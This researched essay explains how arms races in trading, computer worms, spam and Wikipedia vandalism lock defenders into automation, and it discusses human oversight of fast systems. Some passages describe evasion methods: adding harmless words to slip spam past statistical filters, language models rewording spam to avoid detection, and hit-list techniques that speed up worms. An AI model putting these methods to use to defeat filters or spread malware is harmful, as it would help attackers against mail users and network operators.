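# Adversarial arms races that lock defenders into machine speed

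## What locks a defender into machine speed

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. About once a minute in each of Britain's hundred largest stocks, rival trading firms' computers raced to reach a price quote that public news had just made out of date. The winner most often beat the runner-up by five to ten millionths of a second. Humans can't react that fast, so a firm that went back to using human traders would lose every race.

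Machine speed means action that comes faster, or in greater volume, than people can decide on case by case. A defender is locked into machine speed when they can switch their automation off but would be too vulnerable without it, because opponents keep theirs on. Examples include traders, the operators of mail systems, banks, company networks and air defences, and, since 2023, some offices that handle AI-written paperwork. In all these cases the off switch works, and the machines may be doing exactly what their owners want, so lock-in also matters to the debate about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, the state and culture.

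Most automation creates a milder kind of dependence than automated defense does. If a company's payroll software fails, clerks can work out the wages by hand. The pay arrives late and the overtime costs money, but nobody tries to make the sums harder in response. If a bank turns off its automatic fraud checks, thieves notice that stolen cards work for longer, and they use more of them. A rough test is whether going manual would cost the same if nobody outside found out. It would for the payroll office, but the bank's losses grow as word spreads, so low losses during one afternoon without the checks are a poor guide to losses over a month.

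### Too fast, or too many

One of the two ways machines outpace people is in latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. Some defensive weapons can find, track and fire at incoming targets with no human decision. Altmann and Sauer (2017) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that militaries thought this capability necessary because people may not have time to react to a missile or a mortar shell. Hiring more gunners would not help, since each would be too slow.

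The other concerns throughput, the number of cases a defender handles in a given time. A person can recognise a junk email in two seconds. At that rate, a mail provider that receives a million messages a day would need about seventy people reading without a break through eight-hour shifts. If the senders sent ten times as many messages, it would need about seven hundred. The provider can keep up by hiring more people until the senders' costs fall faster than wages do.

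Too little throughput also causes delays. Suppose a security analyst needs 40 minutes for each alarm and so clears twelve in a shift. If twenty arrive every day, the backlog reaches forty after five days, and a new alarm at the back of the queue waits more than three days before anyone looks at it.

American weapons policy has an exemption that covers both problems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts certain weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people. Time-critical attacks pose a latency problem and saturation attacks pose a throughput problem, although the department does not use the terms "latency" and "throughput".

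The usual terms for the human role come from the same field. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. Some American officials have argued for moving from in the loop to on the loop for the sake of speed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command responsible for North American air defence, who told a Senate hearing in 2020 that the military had to get away from the human in the loop in some of its systems to decide "at the speed of relevance".

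DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would rather drop both "in the loop" and "on the loop". A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, and on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the car ahead. The objection is fair, but defining the loop as a single action, such as blocking one payment or disconnecting one computer, removes much of the ambiguity. DiNapoli also complains that "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, which is harder to answer. An official who approves 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each and is still formally in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), published in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, warns more bluntly that shrinking reaction times threaten to turn people both in and on the loop into liabilities.

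### When a slow defence is fast enough

Speed is not always decisive. A bank vault can be guarded by people who take twenty minutes to arrive, so long as the door holds for thirty. Winn Schwartau, an American writer on computer security, applied this reasoning to networks in the book *Time Based Security* (1999). A defence holds if

P > D + R

where P is the time the barriers last, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. The table works through an invented intrusion, in minutes.

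| Defence | P | D | R | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst responds by hand | 30 | 5 | 40 | −15 |
| Analyst responds, instant detection | 30 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Software isolates the machine | 30 | 5 | 1 | +24 |
| Analyst responds, stronger barriers | 600 | 5 | 40 | +555 |

The analyst arrives fifteen minutes too late. Better alarms are not enough to fix this, because the reaction alone takes longer than the barriers last. Automatic isolation fixes it, and so do barriers that last ten hours, without any change in how the analyst works.

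Read from bottom to top, the same table shows how lock-in happens. When its barriers lasted ten hours, a defender could rely on people. Once attackers automate and get through in thirty minutes, the arrangement that worked last year fails, even though the defender's staff are as good as before.

If the software automatically isolates a healthy machine by mistake, and the analyst again needs 40 minutes to investigate, some part of the business stops for 40 minutes. Automatic isolation means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and how worthwhile it is depends on how often the software is wrong.

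The inequality also applies to the person on the loop. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so supervision depends on how quickly the operator can act. An operator who needs ten seconds to notice an error and press the button has little control if the damage is complete in three.

Schwartau's formula deals only with latency and assumes that the defender knows all three numbers, but an attack that nobody detects has no D. The formula is still useful for showing that a defender needs machine speed only when the barriers are too weak to hold off an attacker while people detect and respond.

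### Why both sides automate

A small game with invented payoffs shows why two rivals who would both prefer a slower contest end up in a fast one. Each side chooses to work by hand or by machine, and each cell gives a side's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival manual | Rival automated |
|---|---|---|
| Own side manual | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| Own side automated | 12, 2 | 7, 7 |

Automating earns a side 12 points instead of 10 if its rival stays manual, and 7 instead of 2 if its rival automates. Neither side therefore needs to guess what the other will do. Both automate and finish with 7, when both could have had 10 by staying manual. The three points each side loses represent spending on equipment and engineers, and mistakes that nobody had time to catch.

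This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of the four payoffs. Here, automating alone gives the highest payoff (12), followed by both sides staying manual (10), both automating (7), and staying manual alone (2). The race starts because automating first raises a side's payoff from 10 to 12. Lock-in occurs because, once both have automated, a side that goes back alone drops from 7 to 2. If the 12 were a 9, neither side would gain by automating first, and a manual contest could last. But if both had automated anyway, perhaps out of mistrust, neither could go back alone without the same loss.

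Different payoffs would change the conclusion. If automation left both sides with 11, there would be nothing to regret. Aquilina and colleagues credit the move from trading floors to electronic markets with clear reductions in the cost of trading, but regard the race for ever smaller speed advantages as wasteful. They also show, in a theoretical model, that slow firms can survive among fast ones. A slow firm that posts quotes loses every race over an outdated quote, but the margin it earns from ordinary investors covers the loss, so it breaks even, as its fast competitors do. In the game's terms, the payoff for staying slow against a fast rival has risen from 2 to 7, and the slow firm is no longer forced to speed up. Few defenders have that option. A hospital, for example, cannot accept intrusions and cover the losses by raising its prices a little.

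Rivals who meet repeatedly have a better chance of restraint, because each can answer automation today with automation tomorrow. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the winning strategy, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move. But if each side occasionally misplays or misreads a move, two tit-for-tat players fall into long runs of retaliation, and their average payoff drifts towards what they would get by choosing at random. With the payoffs above, that is 7.75, hardly better than the race.

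Forgiveness helps. According to a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players with these payoffs could overlook 60 percent of each other's lapses before less forgiving strategies began to profit, as long as errors are rare. A defence ministry seems unlikely to be that forgiving. Misreading is also a danger, because a weapon's autonomy depends on software, as Altmann and Sauer point out, and a rival cannot easily see from outside which setting is on.

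### Three kinds of opponent and three ways out

Traders compete under a common rule-maker, a body such as an exchange, regulator or platform that can slow all parties down at once. They don't need to trust one another, because the rule-maker can change the payoffs for everyone. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges collect orders and clear them together at one price, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of a few millionths of a second would then rarely be worth anything.

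States have no such body above them. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and would delegate authority of any kind only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. In remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, he then conceded that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. Work was describing the right-hand column of the game. States can still bargain. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes this as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. But each has to rely on the other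 to keep the agreement.

Nobody can agree on a slowdown with criminals. There are many of them, most are anonymous, and a gang that held back would lose its takings to another gang. Arrests remove some criminals without slowing the rest. Once criminals have automated, the defender can only choose between 7 and 2. Real contests often mix these types, as when a government's hackers break into a private company.

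A defender who wants to return to human speed has three ways to try, and the history of these contests offers evidence on each.

Stronger barriers lengthen P until people have time to act. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confident states are that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A government has time to think if no first strike can disarm it. Horowitz offers this argument as an expectation, because evidence on AI in nuclear systems is still scarce. Opponents keep working to get past barriers of any kind, however, so a P of ten hours may shrink.

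Withdrawal means leaving the contest, as when a shop stops taking card payments online. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dilemma in which either player can opt out for a fixed payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If opting out is worth 8 in the game above, nobody has reason to stay in a race worth 7. If it is worth only 4, the defender stays and automates, but would rather leave than return to manual work, which is worth 2. For a hospital that needs its network, or a state that needs its air defences, leaving may be worth even less than manual work.

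A slower clock for everyone would move both sides from 7 to 10 together, so it is the only one of the three options that ends the race without requiring anyone to win or leave. It also needs a rule-maker with authority over every competitor, which may not exist even in finance. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues in the United States that all trade the same stocks, and an exchange that slows its own clock does not slow the others.

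## Worms, spam and vandalism, 1988–2017

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that broke into computers through software flaws and used each one to break into others. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. By GAO's count, the Internet then had just over 60,000 computers. University experts cleared the program from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, though the auditors thought a few changes to the code could have made it far more destructive.

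Morris's program was a worm. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines a worm as a program that runs by itself and can send complete working copies of itself to other machines. A virus cannot run alone and has to insert itself into another program. Worms can spread faster because they need no human action, whereas a virus often spreads only when somebody opens a file or starts a program.

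### Doubling every 8.5 seconds

The simplest worms try addresses at random. Suppose that N vulnerable machines sit among the Internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses (A), and that each infected machine tries r addresses a second. If I is the number of machines infected so far, then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N), where β = rN/A

Here β is the rate at which one infected machine finds new victims while nearly all the vulnerable machines are still uninfected. At that stage the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, since every new victim starts searching too. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of those the worm finds already have it, so growth slows, and it stops when there are none left to infect.

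Code Red, which infected about 359,000 web servers in July 2001, doubled roughly every 37 minutes. The analyst in the earlier example, who needed 40 minutes to respond, would have found the outbreak about twice as large as when the alarm came in. Slammer, released on 25 January 2003 against Microsoft's database software, fitted into a single small packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in about the first minute. The table extrapolates that rate from a single infected machine.

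| Time | Doublings | Infected machines, if nothing limits growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 14 | 18,000 |
| 3 minutes | 21 | 2.4 million |
| 5 minutes | 35 | 42 billion |

The Slammer worm had only about 75,000 machines to infect, and at full pace it would have reached them all in about two minutes and twenty seconds. But its own traffic choked parts of the network after about three minutes, and it took around ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the machines. An engineer who noticed the first odd packets, telephoned a colleague and agreed on what to block would have finished after the worm did. Network operators blocked Slammer's traffic over the following hours, which eased the congestion that had knocked out cash machines and delayed flights, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

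Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had warned of such speeds five months earlier, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). They described how an attacker could quietly scan the Internet beforehand to build a hit list of vulnerable machines. Starting with 10,000 of them would skip the first thirteen doublings, the slow part of the outbreak when a defender might still be able to respond. Copies of the worm could also divide the remaining addresses among themselves to avoid duplicate scanning. In their simulations, a worm with both features could infect most vulnerable machines in under fifteen minutes. They estimated that a worm with a complete list of targets would need less than thirty seconds. Slammer used neither technique but still infected most vulnerable machines in under fifteen minutes.

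### How fast a quarantine would have to be

If people are too slow to stop a worm, the network itself might be able to. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon, Voelker and Savage asked how good such a system would have to be, whatever technology it used. They simulated outbreaks, varying the reaction time, the blocking method and the share of the Internet that took part. Reaction time included both detecting the worm and putting the blocks in place, so it corresponds to D + R in Schwartau's inequality.

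A network can contain a worm by address blacklisting or content filtering. Address blacklisting cuts off each infected machine once somebody has identified it, so every new victim needs a new entry on the list. Content filtering drops every packet that contains the worm's code, so a single signature of that code stops all copies.

The first simulations favored the defenders by unrealistically assuming that blocking was in force everywhere. The simulated worm resembled Code Red but was somewhat faster. There were 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected one made ten infection attempts a second. Blacklisting contained the worm only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, while content filtering allowed about two hours.

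The equation above explains the gap. With those settings, β is one new victim per infected machine every 20 minutes. If the network isolates each machine sooner than that, the average machine infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out. Otherwise the outbreak grows, however diligently the defenders update their list. A content filter needs to be deployed only once. In two hours the worm multiplies about four hundredfold but reaches only around 0.1 percent of the vulnerable machines before the filter stops it.

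The time limits for blacklisting and content filtering both shrink in proportion as a worm speeds up. A machine infected by Slammer found a new victim about every twelve seconds, so blacklisting would have had to work within that time after each infection. To keep Slammer from infecting more than 1 percent of its targets, a content filter would have had to be running everywhere about 80 seconds after the first infection, which is too soon for a committee to approve a signature.

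Coverage was the other obstacle. Moore and colleagues simulated partial deployment on a map of the Internet's actual networks. Filters at the largest Internet providers, which carry traffic between many other networks, were much more effective than filters scattered among customers, but they still had to cover nearly all the paths between machines. A rough calculation with the same equation suggests why. If filters start after two hours and cover 90 percent of paths, the worm spreads at a tenth of its earlier rate, but by the end of the day, 22 hours later, it has still infected almost half of its targets. With 99 percent coverage, it infects fewer than a thousand machines.

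A system like this would need an automatic trigger and the cooperation of most large providers, and a bad signature would block legitimate traffic across the Internet within seconds. Nobody built one on that scale, and defenders did more to strengthen the barriers. In 2004, Microsoft began to turn on a firewall by default in Windows XP, so many home computers no longer answered unsolicited packets. Large scanning worms became rarer afterwards, although Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008. A firewall also works at machine speed, but it follows a fixed rule that people chose in advance, so nobody has to judge an attack while it is happening.

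Software patches are the same kind of barrier, if people install them in time. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. But Witty, a worm that attacked security software in March 2004, appeared one day after the flaw it exploited was announced and infected 12,000 machines within half an hour.

### The man who stopped WannaCry

WannaCry seems to be a counterexample. This worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017, encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom to unlock them, and one person stopped it that afternoon. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, described how in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The attack had begun at around 8 am, universal time. Hutchins got home at about 2:30 pm, British time, saw reports of hospitals in trouble and obtained a copy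 of the worm. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, mainly to count the infected computers that contacted it.

By registering the address, Hutchins had switched WannaCry off. Each copy tried to reach that address before encrypting anything, and continued only if the attempt failed. After the registration, every newly infected computer got an answer, so the program quit. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy defence against researchers, who often run malicious software in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Some sandboxes answer every web request, even for addresses that do not exist, so an answer from a nonsense address would indicate that the program was being studied. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) also gives the other main theory, that the makers wanted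 a real off switch in case the worm got out of hand.

It took Hutchins some hours to learn what he had done. A colleague who read the code told him, wrongly, that the registration had set off the encryption. To check, he ran the worm again, and it did nothing. When he then blocked its access to the address, it encrypted his test files.

Hutchins registered the address as a matter of routine. He had registered several thousand like it in the previous year, and Virus Bulletin argues that somebody was bound to claim this one. It was luck that registering it stopped the worm. The method depended on a mistake by the attackers, and MalwareTech warned the next day that they could remove the worm's check for the address and try again. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that its researchers stopped a new version on 15 May by registering a different address. A version with no such check followed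 within days.

Timing also helped. The registration came about seven hours after the attack started, when many computers could still be saved. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that 29 of the 34 English hospital trusts that WannaCry locked out of their devices were in two regions in the north and middle of the country. Health officials attributed this to the worm reaching those regions early in the day. With a worm as fast as Slammer, a response after seven hours would have been too late to save anyone. WannaCry is good evidence that a person can beat a fast attack by finding one action that works on every copy at once. It offers little support for handling infections one by one, which went badly for the health service.

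NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm, almost exactly when Hutchins registered the address, and started its emergency plan at 6:45 pm. Advice reached hospitals so late that many made their own decisions. Besides the 34 trusts that were locked out, 46 reported disruption without being infected, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. Staff shared news through WhatsApp. The National Audit Office reports an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, to which both the worm and the precautions contributed.

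Preventing this did not require a faster response. Microsoft had published a patch in March, and the health service's computing agency had sent hospitals urgent alerts in March and April to install it. Properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even without the patch. The agency had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

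### Filters and the people who write to them

Spam defenses need to handle high volume more than they need to react quickly, since an unwanted advertisement does little harm by sitting in a mailbox for an hour. In 2010 spammers sent tens of billions of messages a day, far too many for people to sort by hand, so large mail providers had to filter automatically or not at all.

A statistical filter learns from messages that people have sorted. It compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "pills" is 20 times as common in spam and "discount" 3 times. If the two kinds of mail arrive in equal numbers, and the filter treats words as independent, the odds that a message with both words is spam are 20 × 3, or 60 to 1. No expert has to write rules, and the filter adapts when users mark new kinds of junk.

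Spammers can also use it to get past the filter. Adding three harmless words, each five times as common in legitimate mail, divides the odds that a message is spam by 125, to about 1 to 2, and the filter lets it through. Lowd and Meek tested this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). With no feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 30 words.

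Filters then learn the new pattern, and spammers change it again. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) describes how text-message filters trained on old spam also lose accuracy as tactics change. It cites tests in which researchers fooled every type of filter they tried, including commercial ones. When mail operators shut down badly secured relay servers and shared lists of known spam senders, spammers switched to sending through botnets, networks of hijacked home and office computers that they could rent.

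Language models have made rewording almost effortless. Josten (2025), in *Large Language Models as a Cyber Threat*, shows the basic attack, in which a model rephrases a message that a filter has caught and the new version gets through. By a cautious estimate, based on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails and detectors calibrated on mail from before ChatGPT, language models were writing at least 51 percent of spam by April 2025. Senders used the models to polish their English and to produce many versions of one message, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise a new copy from earlier ones.

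People still use email, even though spam made up 44.99 percent of it worldwide in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), which draws on data from its own products. A mail provider that turned its filters off would send its customers nearly as much junk as real mail on the first day, and more once spammers noticed. Providers are therefore locked into filtering, but the arrangement is fairly tolerable because a mistake usually means only a lost message or an annoying one.

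### Three banks

Filtering leaves the spammer's business intact. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a weak point in that business by tracing it from the email to the delivered goods. Over three months in 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam and visited the sites behind them, concentrating on shops that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders, and for 76 of them they could identify the bank that took the card payment on the seller's behalf.

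Blocking most parts of the business would have achieved little. A web address cost under a dollar, and about 900 companies were accredited to sell the common kinds. Spammers could rent a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for five to ten dollars. But only 13 banks had handled the 76 payments, and three banks served over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller that lost its bank needed days or weeks to find another, because a new account required paperwork, background checks and the consent of several companies. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

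Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to a list of banks that handled spammers' sales. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could open new accounts. Defenders working at human speed could therefore get ahead of the spammers' banking, even though the spammers' software worked at machine speed.

Companies soon tried a version of the idea, using the card networks' own rules rather than the courts. A brand owner bought a fake product and reported the sale to Visa or MasterCard, and the network told the seller's bank to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks over two years and obtained data on which merchant accounts had drawn complaints. All but a handful of these accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows the result of the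 researchers' next purchase after an account went out of use.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made sellers switch banks far more often than they put sellers out of business. Switching was still expensive, because banks withhold part of a risky seller's income, commonly 10 percent for three to six months, and a seller that leaves in bad standing may forfeit it. McCoy and colleagues estimate that the loss could exceed a million dollars.

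The pressure worked best against sellers of pirated software. From November 2011, one large manufacturer complained about every seller it could find and pursued each new account they opened. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 were followed by permanent purchase failures, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. The numbers are small, and a Latvian bank that many of the sellers used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons. But the sellers' own messages support the researchers' view that the pressure worked. One network told its partners that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments, and a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all such networks had shut.

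Online pharmacies, a larger and richer trade, fought back. Some phoned new customers or demanded a copy of their identity card to screen out investigators. These checks also drove away real buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about a tenth of orders were going through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones so that the brand owner had no grounds for complaint. In 2010 close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct trade code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop.

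These criminals depended on a legitimate business, card payments, in which the card networks could change the terms for every bank and seller at once. A month's delay was acceptable because the sellers needed about as long to recover. The method works only on spam that sells something by card, so it does not stop messages that steal passwords or carry malicious software, and spam filters were still needed. McCoy and colleagues measured what happened to sellers' accounts but did not measure how much spam arrived.

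### When Wikipedia's bot went down

Wikipedia provided a rare chance to see what happens when a defender's automation stops while the attacks continue. Anyone can edit the online encyclopedia, and some people insert insults or nonsense. On the English edition, a program called ClueBot NG checks new edits with a model trained on human-labelled examples and undoes those that look like vandalism, usually within seconds. Its operators limit how many good edits it may wrongly undo, and it leaves doubtful cases to human volunteers.

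In the first half of 2011 the bot broke down four times, for days to weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker treated the breakdowns as a natural experiment. They compared edits made while the bot was running with edits made while it was down, looking at how many were undone and how soon.

During the bot's outages, bad edits took almost twice as long to undo. Volunteers took over its work but did it far more slowly. A smaller share of new edits was undone promptly, though volunteers removed the remaining vandalism later. Defaced articles therefore stayed visible to readers for longer.

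This failure was milder than any worm would have caused, more because of the nature of vandalism than because of the volunteers' speed. Vandalism does not spread from page to page, and Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, so undoing the damage takes one click even a day later. Thousands of volunteers were also already watching for bad edits, many using programs such as Huggle that queued suspicious changes for a person to judge. The outages removed only one fully automatic layer and left people and their semi-automatic tools in place, so they cannot show how the volunteers would have managed by hand alone.

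They are also weak evidence of what a determined opponent would do. Most vandals act on a whim and earn nothing from it, and few probably knew that the bot was down.

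## High-frequency trading and the attempts to slow it, 2005–2026

In high-frequency trading, computers place and cancel orders within millionths of a second and usually hold the shares only briefly. A firm that is even a few millionths of a second slower than its rivals loses money to them, whereas the vandals who defaced Wikipedia while its bot was down earned nothing.

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule that helped push people out of this contest. It barred exchanges from trading at a worse price than another exchange was offering, but only if a computer could trade at the better price immediately, so exchanges could ignore quotes that needed a person's approval. Dealers on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor still handled most of its orders. The exchange automated, and by the SEC's figures its average time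 to complete a small order fell from about ten seconds in January 2005 to under one second in October 2009. Even so, its share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79 to 25 percent.

### A quote that goes out of date

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to buy or sell a share. The order book in this example is invented.

| Side | Price | Shares |
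|---|---|---|
| Sell | 102p | 2,000 |
| Sell | 101p | 1,000 |
| Buy | 99p | 1,000 |
| Buy | 98p | 2,000 |

An investor who wants shares at once can buy 1,000 of them at 101p. An investor willing to wait can offer to buy at 99p, but earlier offers at the same price trade first. A market maker is a firm that keeps offers on both sides of the book, such as those at 99p and 101p, and earns its income from the gap between them, called the spread. If one investor buys from the firm and another sells to it, the firm makes 2p a share.

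News can turn that profit into a loss. Suppose a jump in American share prices makes this share worth 106p instead of 100p. The market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell at 101p while its rivals try to buy. The exchange's computer handles the messages one at a time in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, the market maker sells 1,000 shares for 5p less than they are worth and loses £50. Trading against a quote that news has made out of date, before its owner can cancel it, is called sniping.

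A sniper can succeed using only information that other traders also have. Aquilina and colleagues point out that exchanges inherited the rule of first come, first served from the era of human trading, when nobody could measure to the millionth of a second who had spoken first. Computers apply the rule literally. Even if two firms have identical equipment and receive the same news at the same moment, one gets the shares and the other gets nothing.

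### Who pays for the fast computers

Budish and colleagues built a model of this contest. Investors arrive at random and trade at the quoted price. News also arrives at random, and each item makes the share's value jump, which all the trading firms see. N firms have paid for the fastest technology available, so each has the same chance of being first. One of them makes the market and the others wait to snipe its outdated quotes, but any firm can change roles.

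Let λᵢ be the number of investors who arrive in an hour and h what the market maker earns from each. Let λⱼ be the number of jumps in an hour and L what a sniper gains, on average, from one of them. After a jump, the market maker is only one of N firms racing, so it cancels in time once in N attempts and loses L the rest of the time. Its hourly income is

λᵢh − λⱼL(N − 1)/N

A sniper wins one race in N and earns

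λⱼL/N

If one role paid better, firms would switch to it. In equilibrium the two incomes are therefore equal, which simplifies to

λᵢh = λⱼL

Investors pay the market maker as much in an hour as the out-of-date quotes are worth to snipers. In the example, suppose 50 investors an hour each trade 1,000 shares and pay half the spread, which is 1p a share or £10 each. Prices jump by 6p ten times an hour, and each jump is worth £50 to a sniper (6p less the half-spread, on 1,000 shares). Both totals are £500, so the spread stays at 2p. If the spread were 1p, investors would pay £250 while the jumps were worth £550, and market makers would widen it. If it were 4p, investors would pay £1,000 while the jumps were worth £400, and some firm would offer a narrower spread.

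New firms buy the fast technology as long as it pays. They stop when a sniper's income only just covers the hourly cost of the equipment, c. Then λⱼL/N = c, and combining this with the previous equation gives

λᵢh = Nc

Investors thus pay for all the racing equipment through the spread. If the equipment costs £100 an hour, the market supports five fast firms. The table shows hourly income and costs for each kind of firm, including a slow market maker that has no special equipment and never cancels in time.

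| Firm | Paid by investors | From sniping | Equipment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market maker | £500 | −£400 | −£100 | 0 |
| Fast sniper | 0 | £100 | −£100 | 0 |
| Slow market maker | £500 | −£500 | 0 | 0 |

The slow firm breaks even without charging more than its fast competitor. Investors pay a wider spread than they would without sniping, whichever firm they trade with.

The spending has no natural end. If one of the five fast firms gains a lead of a millionth of a second, it wins every race and collects £500 an hour instead of £100, so the others have to match it or leave. Once they have matched it, each firm again wins one race in five. They all have newer equipment, but the prize is the same because it depends on how often and how far news moves prices. Cheaper equipment does not help investors. If the cost per firm fell to £50 an hour, ten firms would race, and together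 they would still spend £500.

Budish and colleagues compared the prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index in New York and a futures contract on the same index in Chicago. When one price moved, traders could profit until the other caught up. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed. The researchers estimated that this single trade was worth about $75 million a year.

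Firms spent heavily to send trading data between Chicago and New York faster. In 2010 Spread Networks laid a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between the two cities, at a reported cost of $300 million, to save three thousandths of a second. Microwave links were soon faster, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass.

### One share's day in London

The futures trade is easy to study because researchers know where to look, but it can't show how much sniping goes on elsewhere. Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so a race looks like a single purchase. Aquilina and colleagues used the London exchange's full message records, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had used its legal powers to obtain. These records include the firms that tried to buy shares after they were gone and those that tried to cancel orders too late.

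The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first one's trade, which usually meant within about 180 millionths of a second. The researchers found 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 share, one of Britain's hundred largest. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed that close together.

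The average race was worth £1.95, so one share's races brought in about £1,047 a day:

537 × £1.95 ≈ £1,047

The 537 races together lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22 percent of the value traded in these shares. Across the hundred shares, the winners made roughly £106,000 a day on this one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year for Britain and $5 billion for the world's stock markets. The world figure is scaled up from nine weeks of trading in London, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other assumptions about what counts as a race.

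Six firms won 82 percent of the races. The researchers grouped these firms by how often they sniped other firms' quotes and how often their own quotes were hit.

| Firms | Races won | Shares bought or sold by sniping | Quotes that snipers hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that mostly snipe | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two that also quote heavily | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | about 20% | about 20% | 58% |

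The slower firms, those outside the top six, won about one race in five, which is more than the model predicts. But they also supplied 58 percent of the quotes that snipers hit, nearly three times as much as they took from others. On average, both fast and slow market makers lost money on trades in races and made a modest profit on the rest.

Sniping costs a person investing £10,000 about 50p, and Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households need not worry about it. They also estimate that eliminating sniping would reduce the cost of immediate trades by 17 percent, which matters to a pension fund that trades billions.

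The model generally describes these races well, though real news is less clear than the model's jumps. In about a fifth of the races, the price had moved against the winner one second later. Snipers act on signals that are usually right, but they have no time to check them.

### What faster trading gives investors

High-frequency traders reply, largely correctly, that investors have never paid less to trade. But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as computers replaced trading floors, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite. Firms were not yet competing over millionths of a second, so investors could have kept most of the savings from automation without the later race.

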